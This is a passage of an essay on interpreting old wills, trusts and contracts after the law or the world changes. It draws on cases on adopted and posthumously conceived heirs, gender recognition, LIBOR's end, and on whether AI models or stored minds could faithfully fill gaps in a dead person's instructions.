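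From 1860 the Commission repeatedly complained that it had to preserve purposes that no longer did any good, and it liked to turn payments for the poor into money for education. In 1894 the politician Jesse Collings accused it of robbing the poor to educate the middle and upper classes. The charge may have been exaggerated, but under the Campden plan half of a large fund for the poor did go to education.

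The Commission was mostly cautious, because an appeal could cost a small charity everything it had. Courts overturned its plans only twice before 1881, and not again until 1910, when the head of the Court of Appeal warned that a case for cy-près "cannot be manufactured". This history gives little reason to fear that officials with this power will rewrite gifts wholesale, but more reason to fear that their changes will tend to favour whatever kind of charity is fashionable, as education was then.

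Trustees could also change a purpose without asking anyone. An Exeter charity founded in 1556 bought shrouds for prisoners executed in the city. When too few prisoners were being executed, the trustees used the income to buy petticoats for old women. In response, the officials who held the charity's investments withheld its dividends.

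## Categories of people whose definition changes

Lawmakers can change who benefits from a will by changing the legal definition of a word in it. Since 1946, Parliament has changed who counts as somebody's child, and who counts as a daughter, in English law. A delegate carrying out an older will must choose between the definition in force when the principal signed it and the one in force when the money is due.

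### The date and the test

Under section 24 of the Wills Act 1837, headed *A will shall be construed to speak from the death of the testator*, English courts read a will's descriptions of property as of the testator's death. The section applies only to the property "comprised in" the will, not to the people who are to receive it.

Ireland's version, in the *Succession Act, 1965*, also covers "every devise or bequest", meaning the gifts themselves. Lawmakers widened it to overrule a 1599 case, under which a gift to a man "and his children" had a different effect if he had no children when the testator signed the will.

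Both sections set a date for checking the facts but don't settle which definition of "children" to use. A gift to "my son's children" can include a child born after the signing without any change in what "children" means, because the testator described a group that could still grow. The dispute starts when the test for belonging to the group changes. The delegate can then apply the old test to everyone, including people born later (a fixed reading), or apply the current legal test (a moving reading).

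### Adopted grandchildren

Henry Hand signed his will on 6 May 1946 and died the next year. He left most of his estate in three equal shares for his children, Gordon, Kenneth and Joan. Each child would receive the income from one share for life, and the capital would then go to that child's own children. Gordon died childless in 1975, and Joan died in 1981, leaving two children by birth. Kenneth died in 2008, leaving two adopted children, David and Hilary (Ashfords, *High Court upholds adopted grandchildren's right to inherit under 1946 will*, 2017). If they did not count as his "children" under the will, his share would go to Joan's children.

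In 1946, under the Adoption of Children Act 1926, "children" in a will did not include adopted children unless the testator showed a contrary intention. Parliament reversed this in 1949, but only for documents made after the adoption. The Adoption Act 1976 treated adopted children as children of their adoptive parents, but made an exception for existing documents. David and Hilary accepted that under these statutes they would get nothing.

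They relied instead on the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires respect for family life without discrimination. The Human Rights Act 1998, in force from October 2000, requires British courts to read legislation in line with the Convention where possible. In *Hand v George* (2017), Mrs Justice Rose held that the exception in the 1976 Act discriminated against adopted children. The UK Human Rights Blog's *Convention's prohibition on discrimination may apply to pre-Human Rights Act wills* (2017) explains that she narrowed the exception to protect only beneficiaries who had done something to use their property right before the Human Rights Act took effect. Joan's children had not, so David and Hilary inherited Kenneth's share.

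Rose denied that she was changing the past. The question whether Kenneth had any children arose only when he died, and by then the Human Rights Act was in force. But she accepted that her approach might reduce the value of interests that people already held, as Lucan-Wilson (2021) notes in *The modern family*.

Five years earlier, another judge, Mark Herbert, had reached a similar result by different reasoning. A settlement made in 1948 left property to someone's "statutory next of kin", and the adopted sons' lawyers called it "anomalous to apply 1948 law to 2010 facts", according to the New Law Journal. Herbert agreed that the Convention could affect an old trust if this caused no unfairness. Law Journals' *Gregg & anr v Pigott & ors* (2012) lists his reasons for finding none. The rival claimants were fairly distant cousins, some still unidentified, while the adopted sons had belonged to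 the family for 60 years. Rose rejected this kind of weighing and thought a court should ask whether the law had infringed somebody's rights and whether the Human Rights Act offered a remedy.

Her method is easier to predict than Herbert's, but it reveals little about what Henry Hand wanted. She never found that he had meant to include adopted grandchildren. Parliament had supplied the meaning of "children" in 1926 and later tried to preserve it, and she changed the effect of that later attempt. She also rejected the idea that English courts must apply the Convention whenever they interpret a private document. If Henry had written "children by birth only", there would have been no statute to reinterpret, and David and Hilary would probably have lost.

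A later court extended her reasoning to illegitimate relatives under a gift to "descendants", a word judges had traditionally limited to legitimate blood relations. Law Journals' *Re J C Druce Settlement* (2021) describes the technique as adding words that give legislation "the opposite intent and effect".

### Children conceived after their father's death

On 31 December 1969 a New Yorker, whom the court calls Martin B., signed seven trusts for his family. The trustees could pay money to his "issue" and "descendants", which at the time meant much the same thing. His son James stored semen and gave his wife, Nancy, control over it before dying of Hodgkin's lymphoma in 2001. Martin died six months later. Nancy then had two sons by in vitro fertilisation, in 2004 and 2006. The trustees asked the court whether they could pay the boys, and nobody opposed the boys' claim.

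Nobody drafting a trust in 1969 would have expected a man to father a child years after his death. In *Matter of Martin B.*, Roth (2007) found no statute that settled whether such a child counted as a beneficiary. The laws of New York and the District of Columbia, which between them governed the trusts, gave rights to "posthumous" children. Read literally, they covered James's sons, who were conceived after he died, but she thought the legislators meant only children already in the womb when their fathers died. New York had recently barred children conceived after a parent's death from claiming a share under that parent's will as children born after it was made, but that rule didn't apply to a trust made by a grandfather.

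Roth gave two reasons for including the boys. She thought the law should regard a child as a person's own if that person does, and James had consented to Nancy's use of his semen. She also treated Martin's intention as decisive. His trusts benefited his two sons' families equally, so she concluded that he had wanted to include "all members of his bloodline".

These reasons lead to the same result for James's sons but would lead to different results for some other children. If Nancy had used a donor's semen with James's consent, the first reason would favour including the child and the second would favour excluding it. An argument based on bloodline would also have favoured Joan's children over David and Hilary. Roth didn't have to choose between the reasons, and nobody knows what Martin would have thought of a donor's child.

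Her decision also depended on the fact that the laboratory's remaining samples of James's semen had been destroyed, so the trustees knew he could have no more children. Legislators elsewhere had dealt with uncertainty about later children by setting deadlines. To inherit from a dead father in California, a child had to be conceived within two years of his death. In Louisiana, the child had to be born within three years. James's elder son was born three years and nine months after his death, so both boys would have missed both deadlines. New York later recognised such heirs too, but only under what Rikoon, a New York lawyer, calls "very specific requirements".

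*Hand* and *Martin B.* differ in the way Waismann distinguished settled cases from unconsidered ones. In 1946 the law already excluded adopted children, so keeping the old meaning would have settled the dispute in *Hand*, and Rose needed a strong enough reason to depart from it. In 1969 the law had no answer for children like James's, and the old meaning was not precise enough to decide *Martin B.*, so Roth had to supply an answer.

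### Legal sex

Under section 9 of the *Gender Recognition Act 2004*, a person who receives a full gender recognition certificate acquires a new gender in law "for all purposes", subject to exceptions. This normally affects how courts read documents signed before the certificate was issued. But section 15 makes an exception for wills and other instruments made before the Act came into force, so a certificate does not change who gets property under them. Craggs's *Wills* gives the date the Act came into force as 4 April 2005.

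LexisNexis' *Transgenderism in wills and inheritance* (2020) gives the example of a parent who leaves 75% of an estate to a daughter and 25% to a son, and whose daughter later becomes legally male. The child still receives 75% if the will was signed before the cut-off, but counts as a son under a later will. If the parent had no other children, there are then two sons and no daughter, and the executor has to work out what happens to the 75%.

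The date of signing decides which rule applies, whenever the testator dies. If two parents signed identical wills on 3 and 4 April 2005 and both died in 2030, the first will would keep its old meaning and the new rule would apply only to the second. Ireland adopted a similar rule in its *Gender Recognition Act 2015*. Under that Act, someone who confirms an old will by signing a later amendment doesn't bring the old gifts under the new rule.

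For newer British wills, section 18 gives a remedy to people who lose out. The *Gender Recognition Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* give the example of property that passes to the "eldest daughter". An older brother who becomes legally female may displace her. The displaced daughter can then apply to the High Court, or to the Court of Session in Scotland. If the court thinks it just, it can order the person who benefited to pay her a lump sum or transfer property to her, or it can have property held in trust for her. The section sets no fixed share, so the court can give her part of what she expected and leave the rest to the new heir.

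The Act also protects trustees and executors, who need not ask whether anyone has a certificate before distributing property and are not liable if they give it to the wrong person without having received notice of a certificate. The rightful recipient can still claim the property itself, except from someone who bought it in good faith. Titles such as peerages keep their old line of descent, and so does property tied to them, unless the document provides otherwise.

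What "moving with the law" means also depends on which law the delegate follows. Herrington Carmichael's *The implication of the Gender Recognition Act 2004 on Inheritance* reports that the Supreme Court held in 2025 that "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act 2010 refer to biological sex. A person with a gender recognition certificate can therefore count as a woman under a recent will and as a man under the Equality Act. The succession rules in sections 15 and 18 of the Gender Recognition Act apply to the will, so an executor who knows only the 2025 decision could pay the wrong person.

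### Citizens of a country that no longer exists

The engineer's trustee has to choose among even more laws. Under a moving reading, the meaning of "children" changes as one Parliament reforms the law, but no current legislature defines "citizen of Yugoslavia". The trustee could use the citizenship laws of the six successor states, or seven counting Kosovo, but would first have to decide that Yugoslav citizenship passed to the citizens of those states. That decision would admit the eighteen-year-old in Skopje, but also someone with no earlier connection to the region who became a Slovenian citizen last year.

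A fixed reading can mean at least two things. The trustee can fix the list of people, so that only those who were citizens in 1985 qualify, or fix the test, so that anyone who met the federal rules later also qualifies, including a baby born in Skopje in 1990. The youngest people who meet the test are now in their mid-thirties, so a training fund is somewhat more likely to find suitable candidates under the second reading, though nobody born since the break-up qualifies.

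The trustee could also apply the old rules as if Yugoslavia had survived. Citizenship passed mainly from parent to child, so the student in Skopje would qualify if both parents had been citizens. This keeps the engineer's definition and still allows applicants of the right age to qualify. But it becomes harder to apply with each generation, because the trustee has to imagine which emigrants would have kept their citizenship and which foreigners would have acquired it.

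Courts have considered a related problem in disputes over pensions earned in the Soviet Union. Natālija Andrejeva, a former Soviet citizen, had lived in Latvia since childhood and worked there for employers based in Kyiv and then Moscow. After the Soviet Union dissolved, she became a permanent resident of Latvia without any citizenship. Latvia refused to count her work for those employers towards her pension, though it would have counted the same years for a Latvian citizen. In *Andrejeva v Latvia* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that this was discrimination.

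The same court ruled the other way in *Savickis and Others v Latvia* (2022), which concerned work that other non-citizens had done elsewhere in the Soviet Union. The court gave weight to Latvia's position that it had regained independence after an unlawful occupation and had not inherited the Soviet Union's obligations. The judges in both cases were deciding how a new state may treat residents who once shared a citizenship, not what "Soviet citizen" refers to now, and a private trustee doesn't owe people a state pension. Still, the cases suggest that following a successor state's law can mean accepting that state's view of what it succeeded to.

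### Statutes and cloned embryos

English courts are more willing to update statutes than private documents. They generally treat a statute as "always speaking", which means they apply it to present conditions, even ones its drafters could not have foreseen. The leading example is the House of Lords' 2003 decision in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which controlled the creation and use of embryos outside the body, defined an embryo as a "live human embryo where fertilisation is complete" (ICLR, *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health*, 2003). Scientists later developed cell nuclear replacement, a cloning technique that puts the nucleus of another cell into an unfertilised egg, without fertilisation. Bruno Quintavalle, a campaigner for the Pro-Life Alliance, argued that the resulting organism was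 therefore not an "embryo" under the Act. He won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Fifth Report*.

The Lords held that the Act was aimed at live human embryos outside the body, however scientists had made them. On their reading, the words about fertilisation described when protection began and didn't limit which embryos received it. Lord Bingham saw no conflict between keeping a statute's original meaning and treating it as always speaking. He drew a comparison with an earlier case in which a judge counted a tape recording as a "document" because one of a document's main functions is to provide information. The judge kept the word's meaning and applied it to a new object.

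This idea is narrower than letting a word mean whatever people later use it to mean, as temporal externalists might. It also has limits. In the UK Supreme Court's *News Corp UK & Ireland Ltd v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue* (2023), a publisher tried to reclaim more than £35 million in value added tax on digital editions, because "newspapers" were free of the tax. The judges all held that digital editions didn't count as newspapers. European law had frozen the exemption as it stood at the end of 1975, when all newspapers were printed, and required courts to interpret exemptions strictly. The majority also regarded a printed paper as goods and a digital edition as a service.

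Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but thought the always-speaking principle was too general, because different kinds of change raise different considerations. For a new technology, he would simply ask whether the invention falls within the old words, given the law's purpose. His distinction is useful for wills too. James's sons existed because of a new technology, so Roth could ask whether they fitted Martin's scheme. David and Hilary's claim depended on a change in how the law treated a kind of family already common in 1946, so asking about new inventions would not have helped Rose.

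### Whether a dead person's words should move

Bingham warned that if courts read statutes too literally, drafters would feel obliged to provide for every contingency. That concern applies at least as strongly to wills, because a parliamentary drafter has colleagues and a department to consult, while Martin B. had to describe his family for decades ahead with only his lawyer's help.

Other reasons apply less well to wills. Parliament can correct a court that misjudges its purpose. It extended the tax exemption to electronic newspapers from May 2020, while the publisher was still litigating over the earlier years. A dead testator can't correct a court, but this doesn't automatically favour the fixed reading, because the court could also be wrong to keep an old meaning.

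Judges can also assume that a statute has some public purpose and read unclear words to serve it. A private person's purpose may have been unreasonable or merely personal, such as dislike of a son-in-law, and English law generally lets people dispose of property for reasons that would be unacceptable in a public body. If a court reads the values of current legislation into every old will, it may distribute the property better, but in a way that has little to do with what its owner wanted.

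A fixed reading is therefore more faithful to a testator who relied on the old definition. A solicitor in 1946 might have advised Henry Hand that he needn't exclude adopted children because the statute already did so. If Henry left out an express exclusion for that reason, changing the statute's effect defeated his choice. But he may never have thought about adoption, in which case the old definition was Parliament's choice rather than his. Most people who use a word such as "children" probably leave its exact meaning to the law.

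The settled expectations of living people are a separate consideration. Joan's children could reasonably have expected Kenneth's share, because the law had favoured them for decades. Rose's narrowed exception would have protected them only if they had acted on that expectation before the Human Rights Act took effect. This seems a sensible limit, because someone who has borrowed against an inheritance or sold it loses more from a change than someone who has only waited. It may still be hard on a person who planned a retirement around the money.

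People who favour moving meanings often combine the argument from equal treatment with the argument from the donor's probable wish. The equal treatment argument supported David and Hilary whatever their grandfather Henry thought, because it concerned what Parliament could lawfully do to adopted children. The argument from his probable wish would need evidence about him, such as affection for an adopted relative or similar provision in an earlier will. If the evidence had shown that he wanted only blood relations to inherit, this second argument would have counted against David and Hilary.

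The argument from probable wishes is strongest in cases like *Martin B.*, where the principal's words left a gap and the rest of the document showed a plan. The engineer's bequest has a similar gap, because Yugoslav law in 1985 did not provide for children born after Yugoslavia dissolved. A trustee who admits the student in Skopje therefore does not override any decision the engineer made.

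## Instructions written to survive change, and who interprets them

The engineer might have filled this gap by adding a paragraph to the will on what the trustee should do if the country, the occupation or the school disappeared. People who draft long-lived trusts have four main ways to prepare for such changes. They can state the reason for a term, rank substitutes for it, give the trustee power to amend it, or set a date when it ends. All four rely on words that can also become obsolete.

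### Reasons, substitutes, amendments and end dates

A stated reason preserves the principal's aim when the chosen means disappear. If the engineer had written that the fund was "to give young people from my region a skilled trade", the trustee could have moved it from telegraphy to network engineering with little argument. Reasons tend to outlast instructions because they use broader words, though this one is broad enough to allow plumbing too. A narrower reason, such as "because the post office is short of operators", would be out of date by now. Relatives can also use a reason to challenge a gift, as Francis Jackson's heirs did when they argued that he had only wanted to free slaves, who were now free. And stating a reason doesn't help if the reason is mistaken, as Henderson's was.

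A ranked list of substitutes preserves the principal's own priorities, so the trustee doesn't have to guess them. The engineer might have put telex operators second and switchboard operators third. But a single change can make every item on the list obsolete. If each of the three occupations had an independent 30% chance of disappearing by 2026, the chance of losing all three would be 0.3³, or 2.7%. If one technology would replace either all three or none, the chance would be 30%. A safer list would mix things that depend on different conditions, such as a technical course, a hospital and a library.

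A list of substitutes also needs a trigger. If the trigger were "if Yugoslavia ceases to exist", a trustee in 1995 would have had to decide whether the smaller federation that still used the name counted as Yugoslavia. Drafters may also take less care over a clause they don't expect anyone to need. John Whewell left the rest of his estate to his cousin Lily Mason or, if she died before him, to "the daughter of Lily Mason". She did die first, but she had two daughters and a son, as Lambe explains in *Wilkinson v Kirkham*. *Interpreting Ambiguous Gifts in Wills*, by Basra, says the High Court had to decide in 2026 whether Whewell meant one daughter or both, or whether the gift had failed.

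A power to amend can deal with changes that nobody foresaw, but it preserves less of the principal's control, because later trustees may want different things. Principals therefore tend to limit the power, and the limits can become obsolete. If the engineer had allowed any amendment that "continues to benefit citizens of Yugoslavia", the trustee would still have to interpret the same obsolete term. If amendments had needed a federal minister's consent, there would now be no minister to ask, just as there was no German Emperor to nominate Rhodes's scholars. American law is strict about these powers even while the principal is alive. According to Greenleaf Trust (2026), someone acting for a person who has lost mental capacity can amend that person's revocable trust only if the trust or the power of attorney allows it.

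An end date preserves the least of the original plan but limits how long a bad fit can last. A calendar date is better than an event because it hardly ever becomes obsolete. Gaspard Farrer's fund was to last until it could help pay off the whole national debt, which it never could. A date can still be too late, as when Benjamin Franklin chose 200 years and apprenticeship declined long before they were over. The principal also has to name someone to receive whatever is left, and in 1985 the engineer might well have chosen the Yugoslav Red Cross, which no longer exists.

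If all these provisions fail, a court can still redirect a charitable fund, but it has no such power over a private trust.

### The end of LIBOR

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, tested fallback terms on a much larger scale than any set of wills could. According to the FCA, the British financial regulator, panels of banks submitted figures meant to reflect the interest rate at which they could borrow in wholesale markets without collateral. Lenders and traders used the published rate to calculate payments on loans, bonds and derivatives. The Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024) puts the value of contracts that once referred to LIBOR at an estimated $400 trillion.

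By 2017, regulators were warning that the rate no longer had an active market behind it. Banks had mostly stopped borrowing from one another in this way, so their submissions depended heavily on judgement. But the number still appeared every working day, and anyone who looked only at the number would have seen no sign that anything was wrong.

Many contracts had fallback terms, but their drafters had planned for a day or two without a published rate. A typical bond told the calculating bank to ask several London banks for quotes and, if too few replied, to use the last published LIBOR. Once LIBOR ended for good, the London banks had little reason to quote a rate for a market they had left, and using the last published figure would turn a variable rate into a fixed one. If a bond paid LIBOR plus 1% and the last published rate was 5.5%, the borrower would owe 6.5% until the bond matured, even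 if other interest rates fell to 2%. Changing a bond's terms could require every holder's consent, and some would profit from refusing.

The parties to these contracts were living people or existing companies, so many of them could agree on something better. According to the regulator's account, reproduced in FX News Group's *FCA confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel*, clearing houses converted the derivatives they handled, most other derivatives moved to new rates under a standard industry agreement, and the regulator told everyone else to renegotiate where necessary.

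In March 2022, Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act for American contracts that nobody could easily renegotiate. It cancelled fallback terms that depended on polling banks or on LIBOR itself. If that left a contract with no workable replacement, the Act supplied one chosen by the Federal Reserve, based on the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which measures the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government debt. Workable fallbacks to another rate stayed in force. If a contract gave someone the right to choose the replacement, the Act protected them from lawsuits for choosing the Federal Reserve's.

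SOFR is normally lower than LIBOR because the lender holds collateral, so the Act added a fixed adjustment based on the past difference between the two. For three-month loans,

replacement rate = three-month SOFR rate + 0.26161 percentage points.

This is the kind of translation de Blanc wanted, and it has a similar weakness. A fixed adjustment preserves the usual gap between the rates, but LIBOR rose when banks looked likely to fail, and the replacement does not. A lender who wanted protection against a banking crisis lost it.

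British regulators kept the name LIBOR but changed what it referred to. After the last bank panel closed in June 2023, the FCA had LIBOR's administrator keep publishing three dollar rates under that name. ICMA's *The cessation of synthetic US dollar LIBOR* describes these as having an "unrepresentative synthetic methodology", because they no longer measured what banks paid to borrow. They were calculated with the same formula, a SOFR rate plus an adjustment, so an old contract could still produce a sensible payment without being reworded. The arrangement was temporary, and the last of LIBOR's 35 versions was published on 30 September 2024.

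The lawyers who drafted these contracts were expensive and had good reason to be careful, yet many of them planned only for a temporary interruption. Testators are likely to make the same mistake. The engineer might have named a second school in case the first was full, without considering that there might one day be no such schools. Congress intervened in the contracts because so much money was at stake, but a parliament is unlikely to pass a law to rescue one training fund.

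### Who has authority after a death

Some principals hope to avoid having to foresee every change by leaving the decisions to software trained on how they think. *Legacy Planning Once Removed*, a podcast by the law firm McGuireWoods, discusses a proposal for "settlor trained artificial intelligence" that would serve as a trustee or decision maker and apply the settlor's wishes in perpetuity.

The law of agency alone would not allow this. An agent acts for another person, the principal, and can commit that person to contracts and payments. This authority normally ends when the principal dies. Gross's *The Law Of Real Estate Brokers* quotes a court's reason, that there "can be no agent where there is no principal". In *Weber v. Bridgman*, an 1889 New York case, the court held that an agent's act was void even though the other party had not known of the death. Under the modern rule, as given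 in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, the death ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice of it. So an AI agent that pays bills from its owner's account may still be able to pay them after the owner dies, but once it or its operator has notice of the death, it normally has no authority to spend the money.

There is an exception for an agent whose power is "coupled with an interest", meaning that the agent has a stake in the property itself. Courts read this exception narrowly. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier* (1823), a borrower gave his lender a power of attorney to sell his share of a ship if he didn't repay the loan, and then died. The US Supreme Court held that the power ended when he died, because he had never transferred any part of the ship to the lender.

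A trust avoids the problem because the trustee owns the property and does not need a living person's authority to use it. AI systems are not legal persons and can't own anything, so a human or a company would have to be the trustee and consult the AI, perhaps because the will requires it.

Someone must also be able to object if the AI's interpretation is wrong. In *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, Crawford (2026) argues that the traditional rule requiring a trust to have identifiable beneficiaries served to ensure that someone with a legal claim would monitor the trustee. The law now permits trusts for animals and cryopreserved remains and, she thinks, most likely for keeping an AI companion running forever, but none of these can sue. Because the engineer's fund is charitable, a public official could enforce the trust, but the official would still need a way to show that the AI had misunderstood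 a person who died in 1985.

### Minds kept in storage

In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a much more powerful version of such a delegate. They ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, would let an institution pursue the same goals for an extremely long time. They discuss separately how to preserve a goal, how to interpret it and how to verify that the institution stays loyal to it.

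According to *AGI and lock-in*, an institution could store its goals in many places and use digital error correction, which detects and repairs damaged data, to make errors extremely unlikely even over billions of years. But a perfect copy of the words "citizens of Yugoslavia" would not help the trustee much. The paper therefore proposes preserving entire minds. If scientists could simulate a human brain in enough detail, the institution could keep a copy of the person and ask what they thought about later choices. Without that technology, it could store AGI systems designed to give mostly unambiguous judgements about new situations. One goal the paper lists is always doing what a particular group of people would have wanted.

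A system designed to always give an answer would solve the trustee's practical problem, but its answers might not reflect what the engineer intended. It could specify exactly whom to pay every January, and store the rule it used without error, even if the engineer had no view on the matter.

### Reconstructing a missing term

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested how well language models can reconstruct what people meant from what they left in writing. They took three real contracts and hid one clause in each. One hidden clause let a musician's booking agency keep its commission even if the concert never happened, unless the agency had been grossly negligent. Participants read the rest of the contract and a story in which the musician slipped, was injured and cancelled. They then chose among four answers about whether the agency was owed its commission.

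Across the three contracts, 465 members of the public were right 55% of the time, 48 lawyers and judges 59%, and six language models from early 2026 were right 88% of the time. Guessing would have given 25%. There was also a follow-up question about the details of the hidden clause. The models got both questions right 54% of the time, and people about 26%.

Much of this success came from patterns common across contracts. Given only the contract's title and the questions, the models still scored 68%. In a larger test with 119 recent contracts, they recovered the hidden clause 94% of the time when it followed the usual commercial or legal rule, but only 60% of the time when it did not. All six models missed the same five contracts, whose hidden clauses each appeared to reverse a conventional rule.

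This is encouraging for ordinary instructions and less so for unusual ones. A scheme to train telegraph operators at one named school was already unusual in 1985, so a model asked to complete the engineer's will might default to what most educational charities do. A contract also gives the model more to work with, because its price, deadlines and penalties all reflect the same bargain, while a bequest may be a single sentence. The parties to the contract had also considered the hidden terms and written them down, which the engineer never did for the student in Skopje. Arbel and Hoffman suggest using their method on wills and trusts. Researchers could test this much more directly by hiding one gift in each of several hundred old wills and checking whether models can recover it.

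The way a trustee words a question to a language model can also change the answer. In an American insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, putting each question in nine equivalent ways. Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same judgement for every wording. In one dispute, a sculptor filled a bathtub with paint, which leaked through the floor. The policy covered leaks from an "internal source, such as a burst pipe". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying, but only 17% of the people surveyed agreed.

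GPT-4 was the strongest model in that study and is now very old. The models in Arbel and Hoffman's tests gave much more stable answers. Manipulation is still a risk, since a trustee can privately ask a question in nine ways and show the court only the most convenient answer. Steadier models may also hide real disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises the worry that a model will give a word a single meaning when people have good grounds to dispute it. For "citizens of Yugoslavia", the useful answer might be a list of readings and what each would imply.

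Arbel and Hoffman propose that parties name the model they want in a "Choice of Model" clause, to prevent shopping among models. A testator could do the same, but the clause would probably become obsolete before anything else in the will. A model named in 2026 may be unavailable by 2036, and its successor might produce a different interpretation of the will.

### Predicting one person's choices

A good reader of legal texts may still be a poor stand-in for a particular person. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges had done roughly the reverse. Someone could reasonably prefer the model as a judge, but it would have predicted those judges' decisions poorly.

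Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested how well a language model can predict a person's answers. They built "digital twins" by giving the model a person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, preferences and background. Then they ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared them with their twins on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. They also measured correlation, which shows how well the twins captured differences between people, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

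| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, religion and income | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to the accuracy achieved with the 14 facts. They improved the correlation, but it stayed low. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports results that seem much better, with twins reaching 86% and about 88% of the consistency that people show when they answer the same question twice. These figures are compatible with the table, because a model can score well by giving the answer most people would give. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) draws the same lesson from personality questionnaires, where a low average error was not enough to show that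 a model had captured an individual.

A delegate needs to predict later choices from earlier evidence. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a Dutch survey that questions the same people year after year. In one test, models received the answers 500 people had given before 2023 and predicted the answers they gave in 2023. A model given no information about the person matched 48% of the answers exactly, and the best model given their history matched 54%. The predictions were worst for people with rare patterns of answers. The test also covered only a short gap in time, so it doesn't show how well models would predict a person's choices after something as basic as their country had ceased to exist.

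Human delegates aren't especially accurate either. When patients can't speak for themselves, relatives often must say what the patient would have chosen, and a 2006 systematic review found that they were right only about 68% of the time. To help, researchers have proposed training a language model on the patient's messages and other writing. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if those writings reveal what the patient wanted, the family can read them, and if they don't, the model will produce a plausible guess based on what people in general prefer.

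The objection is strong where the evidence is explicit or missing, but much evidence is indirect. Arbel and Hoffman's models recovered terms that were not in the text, partly because of the details of the particular contract. A model might similarly notice a pattern across thousands of the engineer's letters that a trustee would miss. It would be safer for the model to point to the letters and let the trustee judge them than to answer as if it were the engineer.

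### Models that know only the past

Modern models' training data also covers the break-up of Yugoslavia, and asking a model to reason like somebody in 1985 doesn't remove that knowledge. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) similarly points out that a modern model retrained on old books has no real cutoff date. Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on about 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English published between 1700 and 1913. As expected, the model assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after the cutoff than to descriptions of earlier ones. But even its better version could explain and correctly date only 6.2% of the earlier events, compared with 34.5% for a larger model with a 1930 cutoff.

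The 1913 model also learned about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because a library catalogue had dated some long-running journals by their first volume. Leaks of later information like these would matter for the engineer's bequest, since a single misdated yearbook might reveal that Yugoslavia had broken up.

Such a model could help a trustee find out what a word meant when the principal used it. Luo and colleagues found that theirs could give both the older senses of some words and the newer ones that came with industrialisation. It could not supply the principal's own opinions, since nearly 98% of its training text came from books in Harvard's library. The engineer's trustee would have trouble finding a model for 1985. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish from before 1918, describes other model families with cutoffs from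 1913 to 1946 and from 1999 to 2024, which leaves a gap around 1985.

### Asking a copy of the principal

Suppose these limits disappear and the trustee has a perfect copy of the engineer's mind from 1985. The trustee asks whether the fund should pay an eighteen-year-old from Skopje. The copy says yes, because people from Skopje are Yugoslav citizens. The answer is sincere, but it assumes that Yugoslavia still exists and that the student is a citizen of it, so it doesn't tell the trustee what to do now that neither is true.

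The trustee therefore has to explain what happened. Once the copy learns about the wars, the new states, the end of telegraphy and the merger of the school, it is no longer the mind that made the will. It may be grieving, or furious with one of the successor states. The order of the explanation could matter too. If the copy hears first about a talented student who can't afford a course, it may decide to help anyone from the old territory. If it hears first about the siege of the city where its cousins lived, it may decide to exclude the people it blames before it hears about the student. In either case, the copy would end up knowing the same facts and would be equally descended from the engineer.

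The best reply is that learning does not in itself corrupt someone's judgement. If the engineer had lived longer, they would have learned all this from the newspapers, and nobody would have said that their later decisions were somebody else's. Medical law already relies on this idea. As *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains, someone deciding for an incapacitated patient has to ask what the patient would have chosen in the current circumstances, which means imagining a patient who knows those circumstances. On this view, the informed copy is the right one to ask, and the change in it is a problem only where it depends on how the trustee described what had happened.

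A trustee could check for that, because a stored mind can start again from the same point. Five facts can be explained in 120 orders, and the trustee could try each one on a fresh copy. If all 120 copies would pay the student, the order makes no difference and the trustee has a good reason to pay. If 70 would pay and 50 would not, the engineer's preference was probably underdefined. The trustee should not then count the majority as the engineer's decision, but might still use it to break a tie. This is close to the adapted version of Field's rule, with briefings in place of readings.

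This reply answers the objection about order better than the objection about content. Somebody still has to choose the five facts, and all 120 copies could agree because the trustee left out a sixth. Opposing parties could each write a briefing, as they do in court, and the trustee could rely on answers that the copies give under both. The trustee could also check each informed copy by asking about cases the engineer had already decided, such as a gift to a cousin in Stuttgart. If a copy condemned a gift that the engineer had made gladly, the briefing might have changed what the copy cared about, or it might have corrected a mistake. An informed copy of Henderson, for example, ought to condemn the phrenological lectures he had paid for.

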